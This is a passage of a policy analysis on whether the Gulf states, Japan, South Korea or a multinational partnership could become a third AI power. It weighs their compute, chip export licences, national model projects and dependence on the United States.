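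India has more bargaining power than its compute alone would give it. Rhodium points out that the United States needs places to build data centres, a manufacturing base outside China and a way to sell AI to companies around the world, and India could offer all three. In return, India can ask for reliable access to the best models. If it gets that access, it will be as a valued ally and host, and it will have less room than before to refuse to align with the United States.

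## The Gulf states

Like India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia hope to host other countries' AI, but they can pay for much more of it themselves. Both have large state investment funds, cheap energy and empty land, and a few people at the top of each government can approve projects that would take years to approve in the EU. But both have small populations. The UAE has about 11 million residents, most of them foreign citizens, and Saudi Arabia has about 35 million.

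The two countries are separate candidates, with their own companies, funds and American licences. They compete for the same chips and foreign customers, and so far Washington has given the UAE better terms.

### Money and electricity

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that specialises in AI, has raised $49 billion through a single fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. That is more than the EU hopes to raise for all its gigafactories. But MGX can invest anywhere, so the money won't necessarily buy computing power for the UAE.

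Electricity may be the bigger attraction. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National argues that competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than the cheap energy.

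The UAE still has to build the power stations for its planned AI data centres. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and data centres used only 3 of those. The planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi would raise national consumption by a quarter. Two new plants should supply a gigawatt each. One is a $6.1 billion solar project, due in 2027, with enough batteries to run day and night, and the other is a gas plant for data centres. Few countries could add that much power so quickly, but the campus would need more than twice the two plants' combined output.

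### The Abu Dhabi campus

Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, heads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Sheikh Mohamed's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

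The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for $30 billion with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026 and are almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. However, The National called the progress unclear in late October. The other four gigawatts are still only planned.

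G42 is building Stargate UAE, but the partners announced in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's best models. If so, Emiratis will benefit a lot, but as customers of a service that American companies run. The whole cluster will still count as Emirati compute in statistics based on location.

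### Humain

In May 2025, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company controlled by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain and Nvidia first planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain now aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

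Humain's orders are far smaller than its targets. In October 2026 it raised its commitment to Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, a twentieth of its target for 2027. About 6,000 of these chips were due by the end of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027. Humain has reserved 50 of the 84 megawatts for an American customer it has not named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

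Humain already uses Nvidia chips to run a cloud service for Saudi government bodies and companies. It also uses chips from AMD and Qualcomm, two other American companies. Amazon planned to open its own Saudi cloud region by the end of 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

The next big site is Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea. Another Saudi company, DataVolt, will own and operate the data centre there, and builders have started on the first 100 megawatts. Nebius, a European cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that capacity from late 2027.

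Humain needs tenants like Nebius because it wants to rely less on its shareholders' money. It is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund, and in November it signed $667 million in financing deals with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Saudi money evidently has limits as well, since these sums are small for a company that wants six gigawatts of capacity, when one gigawatt at Stargate UAE costs $30 billion.

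The table compares the plans with what is under way. Apart from Humain's order, the chip counts are rough estimates that assume the same power per chip as in that order.

| Project | Power | Chips | Status, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | about 65,000 | almost finished |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | about 320,000 | under construction |
| Abu Dhabi campus, complete | 5,000 MW | about 1.6 million | on paper beyond the first 1,000 MW |
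| Humain's order from Nvidia | up to 84 MW | about 27,000 | deliveries from late 2026 |
| Humain's target for 2027 | 1,700 MW | about 550,000 | target |

### Licences with a deadline

The May 2025 agreements did not themselves deliver any chips. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At Humain's ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, a ninth of Stargate UAE.

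*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the sales as part of a wider American policy of "compute diplomacy". The Emirati ambassador to Washington responded to the approval by linking the chips to Emirati investments in American data centres and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

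In July 2026 the Commerce Department's BIS gave the UAE much better terms for buying advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies buy them without a licence. So can G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, even other state-owned companies, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

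The rule gives the American companies approval with no end date, but approval for the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS again.

Saudi Arabia received nothing comparable. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state, not even Israel, has the UAE's new status.

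The UAE got this status largely by helping the United States in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

Critics see another possible reason in a deal made shortly before Trump's second inauguration, when Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company. Either way, the UAE owes its terms to a war and to good relations with Trump, and those terms may not last under the next president.

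### What G42 gave up

G42 had already cut its ties with China. In 2024 it got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft now has a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The UAE then agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

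The clause about becoming American companies goes much further. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. It might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. G42 has reportedly held talks about such a sale. Publicly, it says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

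Washington may accept less than it has demanded. EnterpriseAM suggests that the deadline could be leverage in talks over the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest in the United States, or a way for Washington to back out if technology leaks to China. Washington's objection may have shifted from G42's Chinese equipment to the fact that the company is Emirati.

American ownership would also damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, meaning that they are supposed to keep legal and political control of whatever they run on its machines. If G42 became American, American authorities could use a warrant to demand its customers' data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks this would "fatally compromise" the sovereign AI offer. G42 may therefore have to choose between getting the chips and keeping one of its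 main selling points.

### Falcon, K2 and researchers

Abu Dhabi also trains its own models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, using Amazon's cloud. This took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the same rule of thumb as for Sarvam's model. That is more than five times Sarvam's figure but only about 4% of California's threshold.

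The other main developer is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). It built its 2025 reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has since trained a 70-billion-parameter successor from scratch. These are serious research projects, but none of these models was at the frontier when it came out.

Abu Dhabi usually turns to foreigners for expertise. In October 2026 G42, a G42 subsidiary and MBZUAI each signed a memorandum with AMI Labs, according to EnterpriseAM's *More UAE-France cooperation, M42, Adia, Hotpack lock in overseas* (2026). AMI Labs, the Paris start-up of the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, is working on AI that learns from video and the physical world. Memoranda commit their signatories to little, but these could give Abu Dhabi an early view of a new approach.

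The UAE can attract foreign researchers with high salaries and plenty of chips. But these researchers can also leave, and Iranian missiles are now a reason to do so.

### Shares in American laboratories

The UAE is a large investor in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. At the same time, funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

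Even very large investments buy only small stakes in these companies. If Gulf funds paid for a whole $30 billion round at the $852 billion valuation ITPro reported for OpenAI, they would own about 3.5 percent of the company. They might get good information and a good return, but they could not make OpenAI release a model or hand over its weights.

A much larger stake would not solve the problem either, because the company must follow American law no matter who owns it. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 made no exception for foreign shareholders.

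The money gives the Gulf some indirect influence. A laboratory that needs Gulf money for its next data centre has a reason to argue in Washington for Gulf chip licences. EnterpriseAM adds that AI is largely holding up the American stock market, so the administration would not want to upset a big investor. This seems plausible while the laboratories are raising money at their present pace. The Gulf would have much less influence if they became profitable, or if other investors were ready to take its place.

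### The Iran war

In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September Amazon's website still listed service disruptions in the region. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map supposedly showing its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

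The UAE has since been rethinking the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. It will probably finish the first phase with extra protection and spread the other four gigawatts across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for military data, and interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

Dispersal would weaken the UAE's main advantages. Each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting up the chips could slow large training runs. The sites would also depend on infrastructure that is hard to hide. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, wants protection to extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

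Investment has continued, judging by the deals that OpenAI and Nebius signed in the autumn. But Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, calls the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Saudi Arabia is exposed too. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

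Iran fired at Gulf states that host American forces, so the alliance that brings the UAE its chips also makes its data centres a target. The UAE now needs the United States for defence as well as chips, which makes American demands even harder to refuse.

### Indispensable host or American outpost

The optimistic view is that the Gulf is making itself too useful for Washington to mistreat. American companies are short of electricity, and the UAE can build power stations faster than those companies can get a grid connection at home. Gulf funds help pay for American laboratories, and the United States needs its bases in the region. Export rules give this view some support, since Washington grouped the UAE with China and Yemen for export purposes until July and now treats it much like a European ally.

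On the other view, the Gulf is becoming an extension of American AI. American companies will use most of the Abu Dhabi campus and run its first phase, and more than half of Humain's Nvidia order is for an American customer. G42 has given up its Chinese partners and may have to stop being an Emirati company. Alignment with a superpower is one of the four routes that Chatham House recommends to middle powers, and the Gulf's alignment is unusually complete.

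The second view fits the evidence better. To have leverage, a host must be able to withhold something its partner badly needs. The UAE could cut the power to American data centres, but it would then lose its chip supply, access to the models and probably American protection. It also matters less to American AI than its plans suggest. Stargate UAE costs even less than the EU's gigafactory plan, which is small next to American spending. Some in Washington would like less compute abroad anyway. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the UAE has shown it can keep a data centre secure.

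Still, the Gulf has some bargaining power. The UAE moved from case-by-case licences to licence-free chips in less than a year, which is more than most countries could have achieved. This bargaining power helps it get more chips on better terms, but it remains dependent on Washington.

### The Gulf on the two tests

Both countries fail the capability test today. If each chip equals five H100s, the same generous assumption as for the EU's gigafactories, the first part of Stargate UAE will provide about 325,000 H100 equivalents, or about 12 percent of what ChinaTalk estimates China has. Humain's whole Nvidia order equals about 5 percent of that estimate.

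The UAE's plans are more impressive. On the same assumption, the full campus would have nearly three times China's present compute. No other single candidate has firm plans for nearly as much. But China will have much more compute by the time the campus is finished. If G42 kept only a fifth of the campus, as in the preliminary agreement, its share would be a little over half of China's present total. Gulf developers would also still have to learn to train frontier models on those chips.

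Saudi Arabia and the UAE fail the independence test more clearly than the EU or India. The US government could cut off Humain's chip supply by refusing a licence and G42's by letting its approval lapse, and it can give orders to the companies that will run Stargate UAE. Europe at least has Mistral to fall back on. The UAE could keep Falcon and K2 running for a while on the chips it already has, but it has grown more dependent on American technology as its access has improved.

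## Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea already have much of the industrial expertise that the Gulf states have to buy. Their companies make memory chips, chipmaking machines, robots and cars, and employ large numbers of engineers. Japan has about 123 million people and South Korea about 52 million. Like the UAE, both host American troops and rely on the United States for defence.

Japan's government is paying a single consortium to build AI models for robots and factories. South Korea's government is running a contest among companies to build general models, and it wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

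### Noetra

On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Japan's industry ministry announced that it would fund Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Asia Times reports that Noetra will receive ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years. The five-year total is more than five times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, but the five largest American spenders on AI will invest that much every three days this year.

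NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Noetra has 44 investors. They include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron and three of Japan's biggest banks. Most of Noetra's researchers are on secondment from these companies and from AIST, a national research institute and Noetra's partner in the project.

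Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, used to build language models at SoftBank. According to Stan (2026), in *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, he calls the venture a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI. *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that at the launch he promised the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI. His argument is partly about security. He told Asia Times that if a factory uses a foreign model to control its production line, a change in foreign law could stop the line.

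The same worry appears in the project's official plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, from NEDO, the state agency that manages the money. The plan notes that foreign governments' trade controls could largely determine whether a general model has a market. It calls for public money because the chips are expected to cost more at the outset than any single Japanese company could pay.

Noetra's technical goals are more modest than Tamba's slogan, and it does not aim to compete with OpenAI. The first target in the industry ministry's evaluation plan, METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), is a model about as good as the open models that Japanese companies already use. By March 2029, Noetra should have a model that can also reason about images, video and sound. By March 2031, the model should also handle physical properties and space. Reviewers will assess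 progress every six months and decide whether to approve the next year's budget.

Japanese companies can already download a model as good as the first one Noetra aims to build. But no foreign developer could withhold the next version of a domestic model, and manufacturers may be more willing to have it trained on their confidential data. These benefits justify building the model, but they will not bring Japan closer to the frontier.

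Noetra's computing power will also stay small by the leaders' standards. It plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips in a 140-megawatt data centre in Sakai, near Osaka. Construction should start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Until the site opens, Noetra will use other Japanese companies' data centres. The order is twice the size of Mistral's near Paris and about the same size as Humain's. If each Rubin chip does the work of ten H100s, the site will provide 275,000 H100 equivalents, a tenth of what ChinaTalk estimates China already has. That would be about 0.1 percent of the world total in mid-2028 if world compute keeps growing at its recent rate, or 0.3 percent if it only doubles each year.

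### Japan's other developers

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up co-founded by two former Google researchers, has made the boldest claims for a Japanese system. Its Fugu service splits a task among several language models and combines their work. Sakana says Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at some planning and coding tasks. It released the service on 22 June, while the US government's order was keeping Fable offline.

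Those are the company's own results, and they are weak evidence of how well Japan can train models, because Fugu relies partly on models from other developers. By one assessment, it costs up to five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8, and it is much slower. Fugu lets customers keep working if a single supplier drops out, but it would be much weaker if Washington cut off all the American models at once.

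Sakana now plans to train its own model from scratch. Head Topics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始* reports that training of a small version, provisionally called Sawara Small, should begin in December 2026, and that Sakana hopes to release its weights in spring 2027. A larger version would have several hundred billion parameters or more. Sakana argues that developers use most of their compute for experiments and much less for the final training run, so a small team that chooses its experiments well can partly make up for having fewer chips. The experience of DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories suggests that this is partly true, but they had far more chips than Sakana is likely to get.

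Preferred Networks, another Tokyo company, trains the PLaMo models and designs its own AI processors. Its latest model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, specialises in Japanese and reportedly costs less than half as much as comparable American models. This could make it useful to Japanese companies, but the low price doesn't show that it performs as well as frontier models.

In August, South Korea's science ministry found that Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026 included only models from the United States, China and South Korea. Japan was absent, but so was France, so absence from the list does not prove that a country has no good developers.

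### Rapidus

Japan is also trying to make advanced chips again. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 with government support. It is building a factory in Hokkaido and aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips there from 2027. Its technology would then be well ahead of that in the factory Tata is building in India, and two generations beyond the process used for Nvidia's H100.

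By spring 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, more than it plans to give Noetra over five years. That July the company announced that it had made its first working 2-nanometre transistors. It was still far from running a profitable factory, which has to make billions of transistors on each chip with very few defects. Rapidus also needs large customers, and most designers of AI chips already have established suppliers in Taiwan or South Korea. Preferred Networks signed a preliminary agreement with Rapidus in January 2025, but its orders alone could not fill such a factory.

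If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan for chips. That could matter a great deal in a war or blockade, when Taiwanese factories might be unable to ship anything. Japanese chip designers could also have their chips made in Japan.

But Japan would still depend on the United States even with Rapidus. The company developed its process with the American firm IBM and needs American machines and software, so the foreign direct product rule would cover its advanced chips. Nvidia would still own the designs that most AI developers want, and AI chips need fast memory that Rapidus does not make. Brookings recommends supporting Rapidus where technically and commercially realistic, but doesn't expect such measures to close the gap in frontier compute.

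### SoftBank's larger bet

Japan's largest AI investment has gone to an American laboratory. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to raise $10 billion of that from other investors. The remaining $30 billion is about five times what the Japanese government plans to spend on Noetra over five years.

SoftBank is also one of Noetra's four core members, so it backs both Japan's national project and OpenAI, the American laboratory that the project doesn't try to rival. This is reasonable for SoftBank's shareholders, because OpenAI already has the customers and the models. For Japan, it means that enough private money exists, but most of it pays for chips and researchers in the United States. As with the Gulf funds, SoftBank's stake in OpenAI does not let it overrule an American export order.

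### South Korea's contest

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and required them to train the models from scratch. It dropped two of the teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Naver's model had used part of a Chinese model to process images, which the ministry did not accept as independent work. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined through a second-chance round.

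In August the ministry eliminated Motif and let the other three teams continue (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The decision was odd because Motif had the best score on the index from Artificial Analysis, whose measure also put Sarvam behind Mistral. The scores below are from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

| Team | Model | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
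|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | continues |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | continues |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | continues |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the contest. According to Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*, another 15 came from a Korean benchmark, 35 from a panel of ten experts and 25 from users, including 185 members of the public. A different team won each of the three parts, and the margins were small. The ministry said Motif had strong technology but did worse on usefulness. Motif asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting but promised to review the objection.

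Among the other teams' models, SK Telecom's reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Upstage's model can take in a million tokens at once, and the judges liked the company's work with FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips. LG's model has 750 billion parameters, the most of any Korean model, and ranked ninth in the world for avoiding invented answers.

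The contest produced better models than any Europe or Canada had on the index at the time. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the leading Korean model trailed the world's best by 19 points in January and 16 in August. But the August gap is between Motif's 47 points and the 63 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Without Motif, which the ministry no longer supports, the gap is 26 points. If the index was stable over those months, the teams the ministry still supports are further from the frontier than the best Korean model was in January.

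The ministry's choice is defensible if the aim is better public services, since a model that people find useful may do more good than one with higher scores. The choice fits poorly with the aim of reaching the frontier. Motif says it will keep working on frontier models, but it will have to do so without the contest's support.

South Korea's government plans to choose two final teams in early 2027, though it may change the programme before then. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said there was agreement on moving away from picking a few winners, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 '3파전'*. He wants support that would let Korean developers compete with frontier companies in practice. The government will give details once it settles its budget.

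### Third place in a ranking

Korean officials already present South Korea as the third AI power. The ministry bases this claim on the index, which ranked the country third after the United States and China, and on Epoch AI's list. 聯合新聞網's *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項* reports that Ryu said the country was gradually becoming an alternative to those two.

South Korea's models have a good claim to third place, or at least had one in August, before Mistral previewed Large 4. That is impressive for a country of 52 million. But a country can rank third and still be far behind the leaders, and the ranking leaves out compute, which limits how many people can use a model and how good the next one can be.

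The state's support for the teams is tiny by frontier standards. In the second half of 2026 each was due to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768. Renting the chips for all three teams for six months costs about ₩120 billion (roughly $80 million). At 40 percent of peak speed, one team's thousand chips would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, a seventh of California's threshold for a frontier model. SK Telecom and LG can add their own chips, and to reach the threshold in six months they would have to supply most of the computing power themselves.

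South Korea has bigger plans. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If each chip did the work of five H100s, the order would provide 1.3 million H100 equivalents, almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. But Nvidia will deliver the chips over several years, and China will keep adding its own during that time. Much of the Korean capacity is also meant for the companies' factories, cars and online services. The three contest teams' roughly 3,000 chips are about 1 percent of the number Nvidia promised.

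South Korea's 2026 budget includes about ₩10 trillion (around $7 billion) for AI, roughly three times the previous year's amount. This pays for training people and spreading AI through industry as well as for chips and models, so it covers a much broader range of spending than Japan's grant to Noetra.

### Electricity, workers and researchers

Japan and South Korea lack the Gulf's cheap energy. They import most of their fuel, and neither can buy electricity from a neighbour's grid as France or Germany can. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear power. Japan gets only about a tenth, because many of the reactors it shut down after the Fukushima accident have not restarted. NEDO's plan treats low power consumption as more urgent for Japan than for other countries. Japan should be able to supply Noetra's 140 megawatts, but supplying a campus on the scale of Abu Dhabi's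 would be much harder.

Both populations are ageing and shrinking. In 2024 South Korea's fertility rate was 0.75 children per woman, the lowest of any country, and Japan's was 1.15. This leaves both countries with fewer young engineers, but it also gives them a strong reason to automate, because employers will buy robots sooner when they cannot find workers.

South Korea has shown more skill than Japan at training general models, since several of its teams built competitive ones within about a year. Japan has good researchers, as Sakana and Preferred Networks show, but its public research targets are low. The industry ministry wants Noetra's joint research to produce 30 papers at leading conferences in fiscal 2026 and 60 in fiscal 2028, while NeurIPS alone accepts several thousand papers a year.

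### Could robots make up for weaker models?

Japan's strategy rests on the idea that chatbots are only the first stage of AI. Developers trained them on text and pictures from the internet, which has very little information about how a worn cutting tool vibrates or how hard a robot should grip a part. Japanese manufacturers have collected such data for decades. If the next stage of AI is machines that work in the physical world, those records could be more valuable than additional text from the web.

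Brookings thinks industrial AI is the most realistic opening for middle powers, because American companies are less dominant in factories than in general-purpose models. It suggests that rival manufacturers could each train a shared model on their own premises, sharing what the model learned but not their raw data. Japan's industry ministry hopes Japanese companies will have more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, which it values at about ¥20 trillion.

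South Korea could make a similar case. It has about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing workers, the highest ratio of any country, and it has large makers of cars, ships and electronics.

China is the main problem with this strategy. Brookings reports that China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, around 4.5 times as many as Japan. If factory data is the scarce resource, China is probably producing more of it than anyone else. Chinese robot makers also have a huge home market that can help them cut costs, and the government's current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial policy.

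Brookings advises middle powers not to compete on price. Hospitals, power grids, ports and defence contractors may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is, and would pay more for one from a country they trust. This is a sensible business plan, and Japan's reputation for reliability would help. But it would give Japan only a protected part of the market in friendly countries, where American companies would also compete.

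Robot makers still need a good general model. Noetra's plan starts with language and reasoning, because a robot has to understand an instruction before it can carry it out. A developer with a much better general model could adapt it to robots using data from industrial customers, while a robot maker with a weak model would have trouble matching the developer's general model. Factory robots also can't replace the best models in software, cyber operations or AI research, where the leaders' advantage may matter most to other governments.

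Strength in robotics could make Japan and South Korea hard to replace, as their memory chips and chipmaking equipment already do. That would give them more bargaining power with the United States and China, but it would not make either country a third AI power.

### What the alliance costs

Japan and South Korea have strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington over technology, because neither has nuclear weapons and both rely on American protection while North Korea has a nuclear arsenal and China's military is growing. An American threat to restrict their chip supplies would be serious in itself, and it would also make both governments think about the US troops stationed in their countries, even if Washington didn't mention them.

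The alliance also benefits Japanese and South Korean companies, which can mostly buy American chips for their own use without a licence. This makes heavy dependence look easy and safe, so there is little commercial pressure to end it, although the June cutoff showed that it is less safe than it looks.

Chatham House cites Japan as an example of hedging because the country buys American chips, cloud services and models while building its own systems for sensitive uses. Like India's mix of American chip suppliers, this approach helps if one company raises its prices but gives little protection if the US government restricts access. Brookings points out that Noetra's planned Rubin chips carry the same risk.

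Unlike the EU, India and the Gulf, South Korea can make both advanced processors, at Samsung, and the fast memory that AI chips need, at Samsung and SK Hynix. In a cutoff, Korean chip designers such as FuriosaAI might keep some supply going. But Samsung's factories use American software and American machines that need spare parts and servicing, and their advanced chips fall under American rules. Korea could probably hold out longer than Japan, though with worse chips than its rivals.

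### Verdict on each country

Japan fails both tests. The first goal of its national project is to match open models that already exist, and its main planned cluster would have about a tenth of China's present compute. Japan could keep PLaMo and Noetra's models running after an American cutoff, but it could not expand. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan's position would improve in the 2030s, but the United States would still control the machines and software. Japan's realistic goal is a leading position in robots for customers who will not buy Chinese ones.

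South Korea comes closer on models than any other single country examined here, and it has the strongest chip industry. It fails the capability test because it has far less compute in use than China and its best model was well behind the American leaders in August. The 260,000 chips would narrow the compute gap if they arrived soon and a large share went to a single developer, but that is not the current plan. South Korea also fails the independence test, though it would have more to work with after a cutoff than any of the others. It has a fair claim to third place in AI models but is still far from being a third AI power.

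## A joint frontier project: design and cost

No candidate can match China's compute on its own, though a broad enough coalition might. To become a third AI power, such a coalition would also need a laboratory that could train frontier models and keep training better ones.

Two proposals describe such a laboratory in detail. The Blueprint (Abecassis et al., November 2025) has 29 authors, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its largest projected single cost is about $21 billion, for one cluster of chips. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay written the weekend after Washington cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, proposes a project that would cost about $500 billion.

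### The Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI have to choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, hold back its best models or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

The Blueprint compares four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI. Importing closed models is cheap at first, but the supplier can withdraw them. Open-weight models reduce this risk but lag further behind the frontier. National champions such as Mistral give a country partial control, but they also lag behind the frontier, and each country pays for its own infrastructure. The fourth way, a multinational partnership, is the only one to get the best rating for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost.

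The authors gave that rating to their own proposal. They adapted the table from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) and added the partnership. The partnership's cost entry reads "Shared costs; economies of scale", which explains why each member would pay less than it would alone but does not estimate the total.

The case for sharing training costs rests on how they differ from inference costs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the Blueprint on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can split the bill. Inference costs rise with use, and each country can pay for its own.

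The partnership would pool three things:

- Compute. The Blueprint counts on Europe's public supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany with 24,000 chips, and on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. That timetable has already slipped, since Brookings does not expect the first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028.
- Researchers. This part relies on the count of 87 leading researchers out of 100, which says little about how many would come.
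- Data. Most training text is public, but developers pay experts heavily to write and check examples. Members could share that cost and add data from their own industries.

Pooled compute can be spread across several sites. In distributed training, data centres train the same model together and exchange updates over a network. A French computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on a version in which each centre keeps its own data. Abecassis and colleagues concede that concentrated compute still performs somewhat better, so they propose a few core sites, fewer than there are member states. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people and receive rights to the models in return. Appointed managers would run the project without waiting for every government to agree.

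### What a training run leaves out

Abecassis and colleagues do not think middle powers can match American or Chinese investment in the short term, or that they need to. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money by designing their models well. The partnership would look for similar savings and for new methods that depend less on scale.

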